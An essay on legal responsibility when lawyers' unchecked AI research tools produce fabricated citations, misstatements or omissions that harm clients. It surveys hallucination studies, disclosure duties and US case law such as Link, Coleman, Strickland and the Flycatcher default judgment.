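# Who bears the harm when a professional's AI error reaches a client

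## How does a professional's AI error come to harm a client?

A delegated AI error is a mistake that an AI tool makes in work a professional has handed to it, and that the professional fails to catch. Lawyers, doctors and accountants now hand research, drafting and analysis to AI tools. The person harmed by a mistake often neither chose the tool nor knew about it. That person is a third party to the arrangement between the professional and the tool maker, the company that builds or sells the AI system. The third party is usually the client, but sometimes it is the client's opponent, who has to pay a lawyer to find out that cases cited by the other side do not exist.

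The best-documented examples come from law, partly because lawyers file their work with courts and judges write opinions about the errors they find in it. Courts also had rules long before AI for when a client must bear the consequences of a lawyer's mistake, and they now apply the same rules to mistakes that began with AI.

### From the tool maker to the court

The chain from error to harm often starts with the developer of the underlying AI model, rather than the company that sells the product. Thomson Reuters sells an assistant called CoCounsel with its Westlaw research database. CoCounsel first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now uses Anthropic's software for some functions, according to *Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper on AI that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers released in July. Clark warns that a firm buying such a product may also take on the model developer's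 terms, which the firm never negotiated and the developer can change on its own.

A firm or public defender's office then chooses a product. If it chooses none, its lawyers use whatever they have on their phones, which Clark thinks is more or less inevitable because the tools are easy to reach and caseloads are heavy. Several people in the office may handle the work. Clark gives the example of a defence lawyer whose brief to the Illinois Supreme Court misstated the law. The lawyer admitted using the chatbot Grok to read up on one of the main issues. Minutes later, when a justice asked about the misstatement, the lawyer pointed to the warning flags in the Lexis database and to an associate who had been helping.

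The lawyer who files the document has the first chance to stop the error, followed by opposing counsel and then the court. The appellate lawyer Cynthia Feathers gives this order in *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an article for the New York State Bar Association. The filing lawyer is by far the best placed, because they know the case and have the tool's output on the screen, but they may not have time. Clark concedes that a solo practitioner with an overwhelming caseload cannot check every sentence as an associate at a rich firm can. Opposing counsel has a motive to check, but their client pays for it. Judges and their clerks come last, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) shows from a string of recent rulings that courts agree they are badly placed to check filings.

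Clients can rarely catch the error themselves. Few have a subscription to a legal database or the training to use one, and many never see a brief before the lawyer files it.

If all three checks fail, a judge may decide the case on law that does not exist, or may never hear the client's real argument. The client can also be harmed when someone catches the error. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief with 13 fake citations and kept filing false ones after the other side had exposed them. The judge struck the papers and entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in Ibach v. Stewart because it contained extensive fabrications. In Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a Mississippi age-discrimination suit, the judge removed three lawyers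 from the case, and the plaintiff lost the counsel he or she had hired.

### Fabrications, false accounts and omissions

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case that does not exist, or a quotation that its source does not contain. In Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier, a New York foreclosure appeal that Feathers describes, the borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases, and the total reached 23 by the time the lawyer had finished replying. The bank's lawyers found the problem. Invented cases are easy to find because every American case citation gives the volume, series and page where the case is printed. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produced "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum. Anyone with access to a database can discover this in a minute without understanding the argument.

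A false account of a real source takes longer to expose than an invented source, because the citation leads to a real document that the checker has to read. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case for the conditions under which one court would allow it. The case exists, but it "does not say what the AI assistant said it says". Tools can also get the status of a case wrong. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, published on the legal research website LLRX, relays an instance in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited in support the decision that had overruled it. False accounts are not rare compared with invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026)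 counts 933 matters, out of 2,203 in one public tracker, that involve a real authority that does not support the point. Summaries of factual records can contain the same kind of error, such as a deposition summary that attributes to a witness something the transcript does not contain.

An AI tool can also harm a client by leaving something out. Suppose a defence lawyer uploads forty police reports and asks for a summary. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits a neighbour who told an officer that the defendant was at home. A tool might also leave the appeal deadline off a list of deadlines, or the defence that would have won off a list of defences. Clark notes some ordinary causes of omissions. Transcription software handles accents and poor recordings badly, and software that sorts documents by relevance marks some relevant ones as irrelevant.

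A lawyer can't spot an omission by reading the tool's output. To find the neighbour, the lawyer has to read the forty reports, which is the work the tool was meant to save. The other two checks also fail, because a prosecutor has no reason to tell the defence about an argument it forgot to make, and a judge sees only what the parties file. Omissions must also be nearly absent from any tracker of AI errors, because trackers collect what courts notice.

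Automated checkers also tend to miss subtler errors more often than invented cases. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs, added some false case summaries written by language models, and asked AI agents with access to a legal database to find the errors. Of the agents built on the researchers' own framework, all but the weakest caught more than 80 per cent of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The strongest, running on GPT-5, found 95 per cent of misquotations and 83 per cent of misstated holdings, while weaker models found only around half. All the agents did poorly on page references, largely because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of the passages the GPT-5 agent flagged had nothing wrong with them. The test's five types of error did not include omissions, understandably, since a citation checker needs a citation to start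 from. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper from researchers in Canada, argues that evaluations should cover omitted authority too. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of testimony will contain errors and aims to bring omissions and unsupported claims to the reader's attention.

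### How often the tools err

The figures that lawyers and judges quote most come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025), which tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of legal documents and then write an answer from what they find. Each product hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. "Hallucination" includes wrong statements of law and sources that do not support the answer, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. They are also old, since the team last updated the paper's first version in May 2024, before Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis released the current CoCounsel and its rival Protégé.

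In a newer test of commercial products, *VLAIR* (2025), the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 American legal research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The specialist tools scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80 per cent. On the overall mark, which also counted the quality of the sources, the AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers scored 69 per cent.

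That result matters because the fair comparison for an AI tool is a lawyer working without one, who also makes mistakes. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports an experiment that points the same way, in which 127 law students using a retrieval-based tool produced about as many hallucinations as students using no AI, and worked much faster. But the lawyers in the Vals test had fewer answers that scored zero, so they seem to have been incomplete more often and completely wrong less often. Completely wrong answers are usually the more dangerous ones for a client. The sample of products was also partly self-selected. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never joined, as LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported. The Vals scores therefore leave out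 the successors to the tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested.

General chatbots now invent citations much less often than they did, though the decline has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter were false under GPT-3.5. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so the lawyer has more to check even when the rate is low.

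Retrieval prevents fewer AI errors than its sellers once promised. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems from different combinations of search method and language model, then asked them about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8 per cent for the best combination on the civil code to 48 per cent for the worst on data protection. The systems did particularly badly on questions that rested on a false assumption, which a busy lawyer with a theory of the case will ask fairly often.

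Demir's experiment from October 2026 helps explain these errors. Each item was a passage from a judicial opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, and the model had to pick the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six generative models picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 per cent of those items. A common explanation, which Demir adopts, is that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings and not legal products, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a law firm's software performs. They do show a tendency to pick a wrong description when none is right, which can produce false accounts of real cases.

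None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The best tools may well do better now, but the rise after GPT-4o is a reason not to assume so.

When Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3 to 12.7 per cent. Demir thinks the lawyer or the firm, not the vendor, should decide how much checking to do, which leaves out the client, who has the most to lose from a wrong citation.

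### What the client can choose, and what the lawyer must say

A paying client can ask about AI before hiring a lawyer and can go elsewhere, but a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer takes the one the court appoints. In United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez (2006), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Sixth Amendment protects a defendant's choice of a lawyer he or she can hire, but that this right does not extend to people who need appointed counsel. Those defendants also have to accept the software their lawyer uses. New Jersey's public defender, for example, has been using a trial of CoCounsel that came at no extra cost with its Westlaw subscription, alongside a drafting tool that the state built for its employees. Clark describes the arrangement as careful, but the clients had no say in it. Clark worries more that poor defendants will get worse tools than rich ones, or none, because many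 defender offices cannot afford secure systems.

Telling the client could make up for some of this. The American Bar Association, a voluntary body whose Model Rules most states have adapted into binding ones, addressed disclosure in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a self-learning tool, which might reuse it in answers to other people. A boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. For other tools, the duty to disclose depends on the facts. The lawyer must answer honestly if the client asks about AI, and must raise the subject unasked when the tool's output, such as an assessment of the case's likely outcome, will influence a significant decision.

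The consent requirement protects client confidentiality, so it may not apply to a closed system that doesn't share client data. Such a system can still miss a witness, just as an open one can.

Clark's white paper gives defence lawyers considerable discretion over disclosing AI use and seeking consent. It sets out two readings of the confidentiality rule. One requires explicit consent before any confidential information goes into an AI tool, and the other requires only that the lawyer explain how they plan to use the tool. Clark recommends disclosure and consent where AI plays a significant role in the case, because this satisfies the stricter reading, but notes that no ABA opinion requires consent for every use. Formatting a document or booking an appointment, for example, doesn't require it. Under the paper's less demanding model policy, lawyers need only "consider whether" disclosure is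 appropriate or required. A client may also ask the lawyer not to use AI, and the lawyer should then explain the possible disadvantages, especially if the prosecution is using it. Clark also argues that defenders have an ethical duty to use AI, so a client who refuses is going against professional advice.

Many clients will never hear about the tool, and most of those who do will agree to its use. It is hard to infer much from that agreement. A client who lets a lawyer use a research tool does not promise to bear the harm from its uncaught mistakes, just as a patient who lets a surgeon use a scalpel does not promise to bear the harm from a slip of the hand.

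### Remedy, sanction and compensation

The law can respond to the harm in three ways. A remedy is a court order meant to put the harmed litigant's case back where it would have been without the error, for example by granting a new trial, allowing a new brief or cancelling an earlier order. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct, such as a fine, removal from the case or suspension from practice. It is meant to punish the professional and deter others, and any money normally goes to the court or the opponent. In Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, a New York case in which a firm filed an unchecked AI-generated argument, the judge fined two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 in legal fees and expenses. Compensation is money paid to the injured person for the loss, whether by the professional, an insurer, the tool maker or a public fund. An award of legal fees compensates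 an opponent who spent hours looking for cases that don't exist, but not the client whose lawyer cited them.

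## Why does the law usually hold clients to their lawyers' mistakes?

American courts usually treat a lawyer's mistake in a case as the client's own because the lawyer is the client's agent, someone who acts with the client's authority. If the lawyer misses a deadline or files cases invented by an AI tool, the court treats the client as having done so. A client who wants a remedy has to find a way around this rule.

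The decision courts cite most often for the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Link v. Wabash Railroad Co.* (1962), a case that began when a lawyer missed a meeting.

### The missed conference

William Link sued a railroad in August 1954 over injuries from a collision with a train standing across an Indiana highway. The trial judge wrongly dismissed the case in 1955, an appeals court revived it the next year, and each side later had a trial date postponed. Link's side took 19 months to answer written questions from the railroad. In September 1960 the judge called the lawyers to a conference in Hammond at 1 p.m. on 12 October. Around 10.45 that morning, Link's lawyer telephoned from Indianapolis, about 160 miles away, and left a message that he was busy with papers for another court and could come the next afternoon or the day after. The judge dismissed the case two hours after the conference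 was due to start. By then it was too late to file a new suit, so Link lost his claim.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal four to three. Justice Harlan's majority opinion relied on the whole history of delay and left open whether one missed conference would have been enough. Harlan thought the result fair to Link, who had chosen the lawyer and could not escape the consequences of what this "freely selected agent" did or failed to do. Any other rule, in Harlan's view, would be inconsistent with a system in which people litigate through representatives. Link could sue the lawyer for malpractice, whereas keeping the case alive would make the defendant, the railroad, suffer for the failings of Link's lawyer. Harlan also thought trial judges needed the power to clear stale cases so that others could be heard.

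Justice Black dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren. He argued that Link had trusted a licensed lawyer and had no way of knowing that the case was in danger. A person hiring a lawyer for perhaps the first time may pick one of the best or one of the worst, and can't be expected to supervise the daily work. Black was sure that the Court would have reversed a fine of several thousand dollars on Link for the lawyer's neglect, yet it let the judge dismiss a claim that might have been worth far more. He proposed that courts be required to warn clients personally before dismissing their cases for a lawyer's neglect.

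Black also did not see how making the railroad defend a lawsuit on the merits would punish it. That is a good answer where the opponent would only lose an unearned victory, but a weaker one after six years of delay, when witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw. Fairness to the opponent is therefore a better reason for enforcing deadlines than for holding a client to a fabricated citation that someone finds within days. In that case the opponent has lost some time and legal fees, and the judge can order the lawyer to pay the fees.

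### Clients who chose neither the lawyer nor the tool

Harlan's argument from free choice works best for a large company that regularly hires outside lawyers. If such a client bears the consequences of its lawyers' errors, it has a reason to ask them about AI and have its own staff read the drafts. The argument is weaker for someone hiring a lawyer for the first time, and it fails for a defendant who has to take the lawyer the court appoints. Even a client who chose a lawyer carefully did not choose an AI tool that the lawyer never mentioned.

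The rule also binds people with appointed lawyers, so it does not depend on the client's free choice of lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to such a client in *Murray v. Carrier* (1986). A Virginia jury convicted Clifford Carrier of rape and abduction in 1977. His court-appointed lawyer had twice asked to see the victim's statements to the police, but the judge read them privately and refused. The lawyer listed this refusal among seven errors in the notice of appeal but, without consulting Carrier, left it out of the petition that followed. Under Virginia's rules, an error missing from the petition was lost.

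Carrier later asked a federal court to review the conviction through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging whether a prisoner is lawfully held. A federal court will normally refuse to hear a claim if the prisoner did not raise it properly in the state courts. To overcome this, the prisoner must show "cause" for the failure and harm resulting from it. The Court held that a competent lawyer's oversight is not cause. Justice O'Connor saw "no inequity" in making the prisoner bear the risk of the lawyer's error.

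O'Connor's reasons were about finality, the interest in having a case end and stay ended, so they apply no matter who chose the lawyer. An accidental omission harms the state as much as a deliberate one, because its courts lose the chance to correct the error and the conviction stays open to challenge for longer. If accidents were an excuse, federal judges would also have to hold hearings to find out why lawyers had left things out.

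Much the same happens when an AI tool leaves the best argument off a list and the lawyer doesn't notice. The client might argue that the lawyer never exercised any judgment on the point. The appeals court in Carrier's case had accepted a similar argument, reasoning that a lawyer who forgets, unlike one who makes a bad tactical decision, has exercised no judgment for the client. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that distinction. It left an exception for an extraordinary case in which a constitutional violation has probably led to the conviction of an innocent person, and it sent Carrier's case back to determine whether the victim's statements would establish his innocence.

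### When the state bears the risk

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Coleman v. Thompson* (1991) when a defence lawyer's error counts against the state. Roger Coleman, who was on death row in Virginia, lost the chance to have several constitutional claims heard in federal court because his lawyers had filed a state appeal three days late. He argued that a sufficiently bad mistake should no longer count as the client's. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, replied that an error is attributed to the state only if it amounts to ineffective assistance of counsel, regardless of how serious the error is. Ineffective assistance means that the lawyer performed so badly that the defendant was denied the constitutional right to counsel. The state is responsible for securing that right at a trial and on a first appeal, so it bears the consequences when the right is violated.

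Coleman's lawyers had missed a deadline in a challenge to his conviction after the ordinary appeal was over. The Constitution gives no right to a lawyer at that stage, so no mistake by his lawyers could violate the Constitution, and Coleman bore the whole risk. The same division applies to AI errors. If a lawyer's unchecked AI research loses a good argument on the first appeal, the prisoner can at least claim ineffective assistance, but in an appeal like Coleman's, the prisoner bears the loss however careless the lawyer was.

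In Martinez v. Ryan (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court made a narrow exception for prisoners in states that do not let them challenge their trial lawyer's performance until the first proceeding after the appeal. If a prisoner has no lawyer in that proceeding, or an inadequate one, that can count as cause for failing to raise the challenge. Shinn v. Ramirez (2022) made the exception much less useful by stopping most of these prisoners from presenting new evidence in federal court.

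Coleman's use of agency law is open to question. O'Connor cited the rule that an employer is liable for harm an employee negligently causes at work. That rule protects outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery driver. In Coleman, the negligence mainly hurt the principal, and the outsider was the state, which had received a document three days late. Justice Blackmun's dissent complained that the majority listed the state's interests at length and never mentioned Coleman's interest in having a court hear his challenge to his death sentence.

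### Abandonment and extraordinary circumstances

A lawyer who has stopped acting for a client is no longer that client's agent, a principle the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) applied in Maples v. Thomas. Two volunteer lawyers from the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell represented Cory Maples, who was on death row in Alabama. Both left the firm without telling Maples or the court. When the state court rejected his challenge to the conviction, its notices to the two lawyers came back unopened, and the clerk did not try again. A local lawyer received a copy but did nothing, and the 42-day deadline to appeal passed. Maples learned of the missed deadline from a letter that a lawyer for the state sent directly to him in prison.

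The justices held, seven to two, that the missed deadline was not Maples's fault. A client bears the risk of an agent's negligence, but lawyers who abandon a client without notice are no longer his agents, and he can't be blamed for failing to act when he has no reason to think he has no lawyer. Maples still had to show that the missed deadline had harmed him, and the Court sent the case back on that question, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Maples v. Thomas*.

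Holland v. Florida (2010) concerned the one-year limit for asking a federal court to review a state conviction. Albert Holland had written repeatedly to his appointed lawyer about the case and the need to file on time, but the lawyer missed the deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges can extend the limit if a prisoner pursued his rights diligently and extraordinary circumstances kept him from filing on time. A lawyer's ordinary miscalculation does not qualify, but serious misconduct can. In Maples, the Court drew on Justice Alito's separate opinion in Holland, which treated a lawyer's abandonment of a client as a circumstance beyond the client's control.

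Neither exception fits a typical delegated AI error. A lawyer who files a chatbot's brief without reading it has done the job badly, but is still filing papers, answering letters and appearing in court for the client. Maples would help if the lawyer had handed the client's case to a tool and stopped paying attention to the case altogether. Holland had also spotted the danger and tried to make his lawyer act, which a client can't do without knowing that the lawyer uses AI.

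### Reopening a civil judgment

Civil litigants can also ask a court to reopen a final judgment under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Harlan called an "escape hatch" and Link never tried. The rule allows relief for mistake, excusable neglect, new evidence or fraud, among other grounds, and a catch-all clause covers any other reason that justifies relief. For default judgments, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considers whether the default was wilful, whether reopening the case would harm the opponent, and whether the defaulting party has a real defence, as it noted in *Saidnia v. Nimbus Mining LLC* (2024).

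Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a lawyer's gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, is enough for the catch-all clause. In Community Dental Services v. Tani (2002), the Ninth Circuit reopened a default judgment against a dentist in a trademark case. The dentist's lawyer had ignored court orders while telling the client that all was well, which the court treated as virtual abandonment. The Seventh Circuit had refused relief in United States v. 7108 West Grand Avenue (1994). It reasoned that if ordinary negligence binds the client, worse negligence should too, and that lawyers would be more neglectful if their clients didn't bear the consequences.

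The Second Circuit, which covers New York, generally refuses relief for gross negligence too. It made an exception in United States v. Cirami (1977) for clients whose lawyer, apparently because of a psychological disorder, had almost entirely neglected their case while assuring them he was handling it.

The Seventh Circuit's argument about incentives assumes that clients can influence how their lawyers work. The dentist in Tani could hardly do so, since he had asked about the case and received false answers. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems better for clients like him.

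State courts have their own rules and can be more generous to clients. In January 2020 a New York judge, Justice Borrok, set aside a default because the lawyer, not the client, was to blame for missing court conferences, according to a headline from the law firm Schlam Stone. Much the same failure had ended Link's case.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

On 5 February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied the rule from *Link* to fabricated citations. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of online sellers for trademark infringement and other wrongs. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that Flycatcher accused them of selling its toys at unusually low prices. One of the sellers was Affable Avenue, whose lawyer, Steven Feldman, practised alone.

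On 20 June 2025, Feldman asked the court to dismiss the case. Besides the 13 invented cases, the brief attributed quotations to eight real cases that did not contain them. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, noticed the errors within two days and urged Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive database subscription and could not verify some citations, then asked MacMull to check a new draft. Feldman also falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. MacMull told the court on 26 June.

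Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not strike the brief and sanction him. He answered a day late, and his answer contained another false quotation. He attributed it to Mata v. Avianca, the best-known early case about fake AI citations, but the words came from an article on a law firm's website. On 18 July Failla refused to let him replace the original brief. She told him that every lawyer must know how to check that a case exists, and called him to a hearing.

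On 8 August, while waiting for the hearing, Feldman submitted a third document, a reply brief. It cited a nonexistent case, Himmelstein v. Comcast, instead of a real Himmelstein decision that he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit. Failla then warned that she was considering sanctions against both Feldman and Affable, including a default judgment.

At the hearing on 22 August, Feldman admitted under oath that he had not fully checked the first brief. He had run it through AI programs three times instead. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go. Failla found that Feldman had used AI to produce all three filings and had acted in bad faith, because he either knew the citations were likely to be false or deliberately avoided finding out.

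Courts in New York's federal system weigh five factors before ending a case as a punishment: whether the misconduct was in intentional bad faith, how much it harmed the injured party, whether it formed a pattern, whether and when anyone corrected it, and whether more is likely. Failla found that all five weighed against Feldman. The harm was the time and money the court and the other parties spent on his filings. She gave most weight to the pattern, because he kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. She struck Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, leaving the amount of damages for later. She also allowed MacMull to apply for legal fees from Feldman.

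Failla addressed Affable's responsibility in a single sentence, writing that Feldman's lack of time excused neither him nor his client because, under Link, each party is answerable for its lawyer's acts. She did not say whether Affable knew that Feldman used AI, whether it had seen the warnings, or whether anyone from the company attended the hearing. In her account, the warnings went to Feldman. The first one that mentioned a default judgment came after the last faulty filing, so even a client who read it at once could not have prevented those filings.

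In the New York foreclosure appeal Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier, by contrast, the client had taken part in the conduct the court punished. The court fined the borrower $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and according to Feathers's NYSBA article, the borrower had filed several motions of his own. Only the lawyer paid the separate $5,000 penalty for the fabricated citations.

### Was the default judgment right?

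There is a reasonable case for the default judgment. Affable was a business that chose its own lawyer. Feldman kept submitting false filings despite another lawyer's complaints and two court orders, and each one cost other people money. If the court had accepted a corrected brief, Affable would have gained several months' delay and a second attempt at its argument from its lawyer's misconduct. Some clients would be tempted to exploit a rule like that. The default judgment also left Affable with some protection, because Flycatcher still has to prove its damages and Affable can try to recover its loss from Feldman. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, assumes that the client's potential remedy is now a malpractice suit.

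But the court could have protected everyone else by removing Feldman. Failla's fifth factor, the likelihood of more misconduct, was a good reason to remove him but was little evidence of what a new lawyer would have done. She wrote that she had carefully considered whether a lesser sanction would be enough, but she did not explain why removing Feldman and giving Affable a few weeks to replace him would have failed. She had already allowed another defendant, Valley Bodega, to rely on MacMull's brief instead of writing its own. Affable could have done the same for any arguments the two companies shared.

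Other federal judges have chosen lesser penalties for similar conduct. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute after three filings with false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. In a Connecticut trademark case, a judge found bad faith in two error-filled motions and fined the defence lawyer $3,500, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*. That lawyer had shown remorse and promised to check citations differently, so the case for leniency was stronger than Feldman's, though not obviously so from the clients' point of view.

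None of the five factors concerns the client's own conduct. Federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware use a different list, from Poulis v. State Farm (1984), which begins with the extent of the party's personal responsibility. Rule 11, the federal rule on improper filings that Failla relied on, forbids judges to fine a represented client for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments. It is hard to see why a client considered too blameless to fine should lose the whole case, which may cost far more. Black raised this objection in Link. It has more force here because the judge in Link was at least punishing years of delay in the client's own lawsuit.

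The case against the default judgment is stronger, mainly because Failla had a fairer option. She could have sent her warning to Affable itself and given it time to find another lawyer. If the company had then kept Feldman and he had filed another false citation, it would have had little reason to complain. This option would have delayed Flycatcher by a few weeks, but the judge could have made Feldman pay for the delay.

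There are no public reports of an appeal, a motion to undo the judgment, or a damages award. Law360's page tracking the case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. et al v. Affable Avenue LLC et al*, still listed only the February ruling in May 2026. The lack of an appeal is not surprising, since a party must normally wait until the trial court has finished the whole case, and in February the damages and the claims against other defendants were still undecided. Until the court enters a final judgment, Failla can also change her ruling without applying the stricter test of Rule 60(b). After final judgment, Affable would have to persuade a court in the Second Circuit that a lawyer who kept filing papers and came to the hearing had in effect abandoned his client.

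## When does a lawyer's AI error entitle a convicted person to a new trial?

A convicted person can ask for a new trial by arguing that a lawyer's mistakes violated the constitutional right to counsel. Affable Avenue could not make this argument because the right covers criminal cases, not trademark suits. The convicted person has to prove that the lawyer's work was unacceptably bad and that better work might well have changed the outcome. An unchecked AI error will often meet the first requirement, but the second is much harder to prove.

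### The Strickland test

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a death-penalty case from Florida. David Washington committed three murders in 1976, confessed, and pleaded guilty against his lawyer's advice. The lawyer, who thought the case was hopeless, spoke to Washington's wife and mother by telephone before the sentencing hearing but did not look for other character witnesses or ask for a psychiatric examination. He relied on Washington's remorse and on what Washington had already told the judge about being under extreme stress. The judge had said he respected people who admitted responsibility, but imposed three death sentences. Washington's new lawyers then collected statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have spoken for him.

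Under Justice O'Connor's majority opinion, a defendant in this position must prove that the lawyer's performance was deficient, meaning that it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness under the professional norms of the time. Judges start from a strong presumption that the lawyer acted reasonably. They have to look at the case as the lawyer saw it then, because almost any decision can look foolish after a conviction. If a lawyer thoroughly investigated the law and the facts before choosing a strategy, the choice is almost impossible to challenge. If the lawyer investigated less, the choice is reasonable only to the extent that it was reasonable to limit the investigation.

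The defendant must also prove prejudice, a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. O'Connor defined a reasonable probability as one large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. A conceivable effect is not enough, since nearly everything a lawyer does has one, but the defendant does not have to show that the error more likely than not changed the result. Courts require that showing when new evidence turns up after an otherwise fair trial. O'Connor thought that less proof should be enough when the lawyer was incompetent, because the trial itself was then unfair. A judge who believes that the jury would probably have convicted anyway can therefore still order a new trial.

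People who know the field well can misstate the test. *Court Rejects Ineffective Assistance For Using AI In Closing*, a post on the criminal defence blog Simple Justice, described it as whether a better performance would "probably" have won. A reader, Jeffrey Gamso, corrected the post by quoting *Strickland* and wished that courts would apply the standard as written, which requires only a "reasonable probability" of a different result. Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, expected the difference to matter only in the rarest case.

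Washington failed both parts of the test. His lawyer had a reason to keep out further evidence about his character and mental state, because the prosecution could have responded with its own. The new psychiatric reports contradicted the claim of extreme disturbance, and the 14 statements were unlikely to outweigh three murders. Florida executed Washington two months after the decision.

A judge can reject a claim on either ground, and O'Connor advised judges to go straight to prejudice where that was easier. A court can therefore reject a claim about an AI error without deciding whether a competent lawyer would have used the tool that way.

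### Why the defendant has to prove prejudice

O'Connor reasoned that the right to counsel exists to produce a fair trial with a reliable result, so an error that did not affect the result is no reason to undo it. She also noted that lawyers' mistakes vary endlessly and that a move that ruins one case may win another, so judges cannot sort errors in advance into harmful and harmless kinds. Prosecutors cannot prevent the errors either. She argued that judges should defer to defence lawyers partly because easy challenges would lead, after many convictions, to a second trial about the lawyer's performance, and might discourage lawyers from taking appointed cases.

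Justice Marshall dissented, in an opinion that LibreTexts' *Strickland v. Washington (1984)* reprints. He thought that telling lawyers to behave reasonably gave them almost no guidance. His main practical objection to the prejudice test was that judges reading a transcript often cannot know what a good lawyer would have done. Good lawyers sometimes defeat a prosecution that looks unbeatable, and evidence of harm may be missing from the transcript because the defendant's lawyer was too incompetent to put it there. Marshall found it "senseless" to make the defendant prove harm in those conditions. He also believed that even a plainly guilty person has a right to a fair procedure, which a trial with an incompetent lawyer does not provide.

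Marshall's practical objection applies especially well to AI omissions. If a tool leaves a witness out of a summary and the lawyer never calls that witness, the transcript contains no testimony from them for a judge to weigh. But O'Connor's point about variety is a good argument against ordering a new trial for every AI error. The same tool can get a page number wrong and leave out an alibi witness, and only the second error could plausibly have changed a verdict.

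The argument that the state cannot prevent defence lawyers' errors is weaker where the state supplies the software, as New Jersey does with its own drafting tool. Under *Coleman* the state is still not legally responsible for every mistake, but a state that chooses the tool can test it and pay for enough lawyers to check its output.

### When courts presume prejudice

In a few situations the defendant does not have to prove prejudice. The U.S. Supreme Court described the main ones in *United States v. Cronic*. Courts presume prejudice if the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage, if the lawyer entirely failed to test the prosecution's case, or if hardly any lawyer could have defended the client effectively in the circumstances.

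Cronic shows how narrow the presumption of prejudice is. Harrison Cronic faced fraud charges over a scheme involving more than $9 million in cheques. Shortly before trial his lawyer withdrew, and the judge appointed a young real-estate lawyer who had never tried a case before a jury and gave him 25 days to prepare. The government had spent more than four years investigating. The Court still refused to apply the presumption and required Cronic to point to specific errors by his lawyer.

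LibreTexts notes that some appeals courts have applied the Cronic presumption of prejudice to lawyers who slept through a trial or asked no questions on cross-examination. A lawyer who reads a closing argument written by a chatbot has done more than those lawyers did. In Bell v. Cone (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to presume prejudice even though the defence lawyer gave no closing argument at a death-sentencing hearing. It held that the failure to test the prosecution's case must be complete. Cronic might help a defendant whose lawyer did nothing in court except repeat an AI tool's suggestions, but the prosecution would argue that the lawyer had still asked questions and made arguments, however badly.

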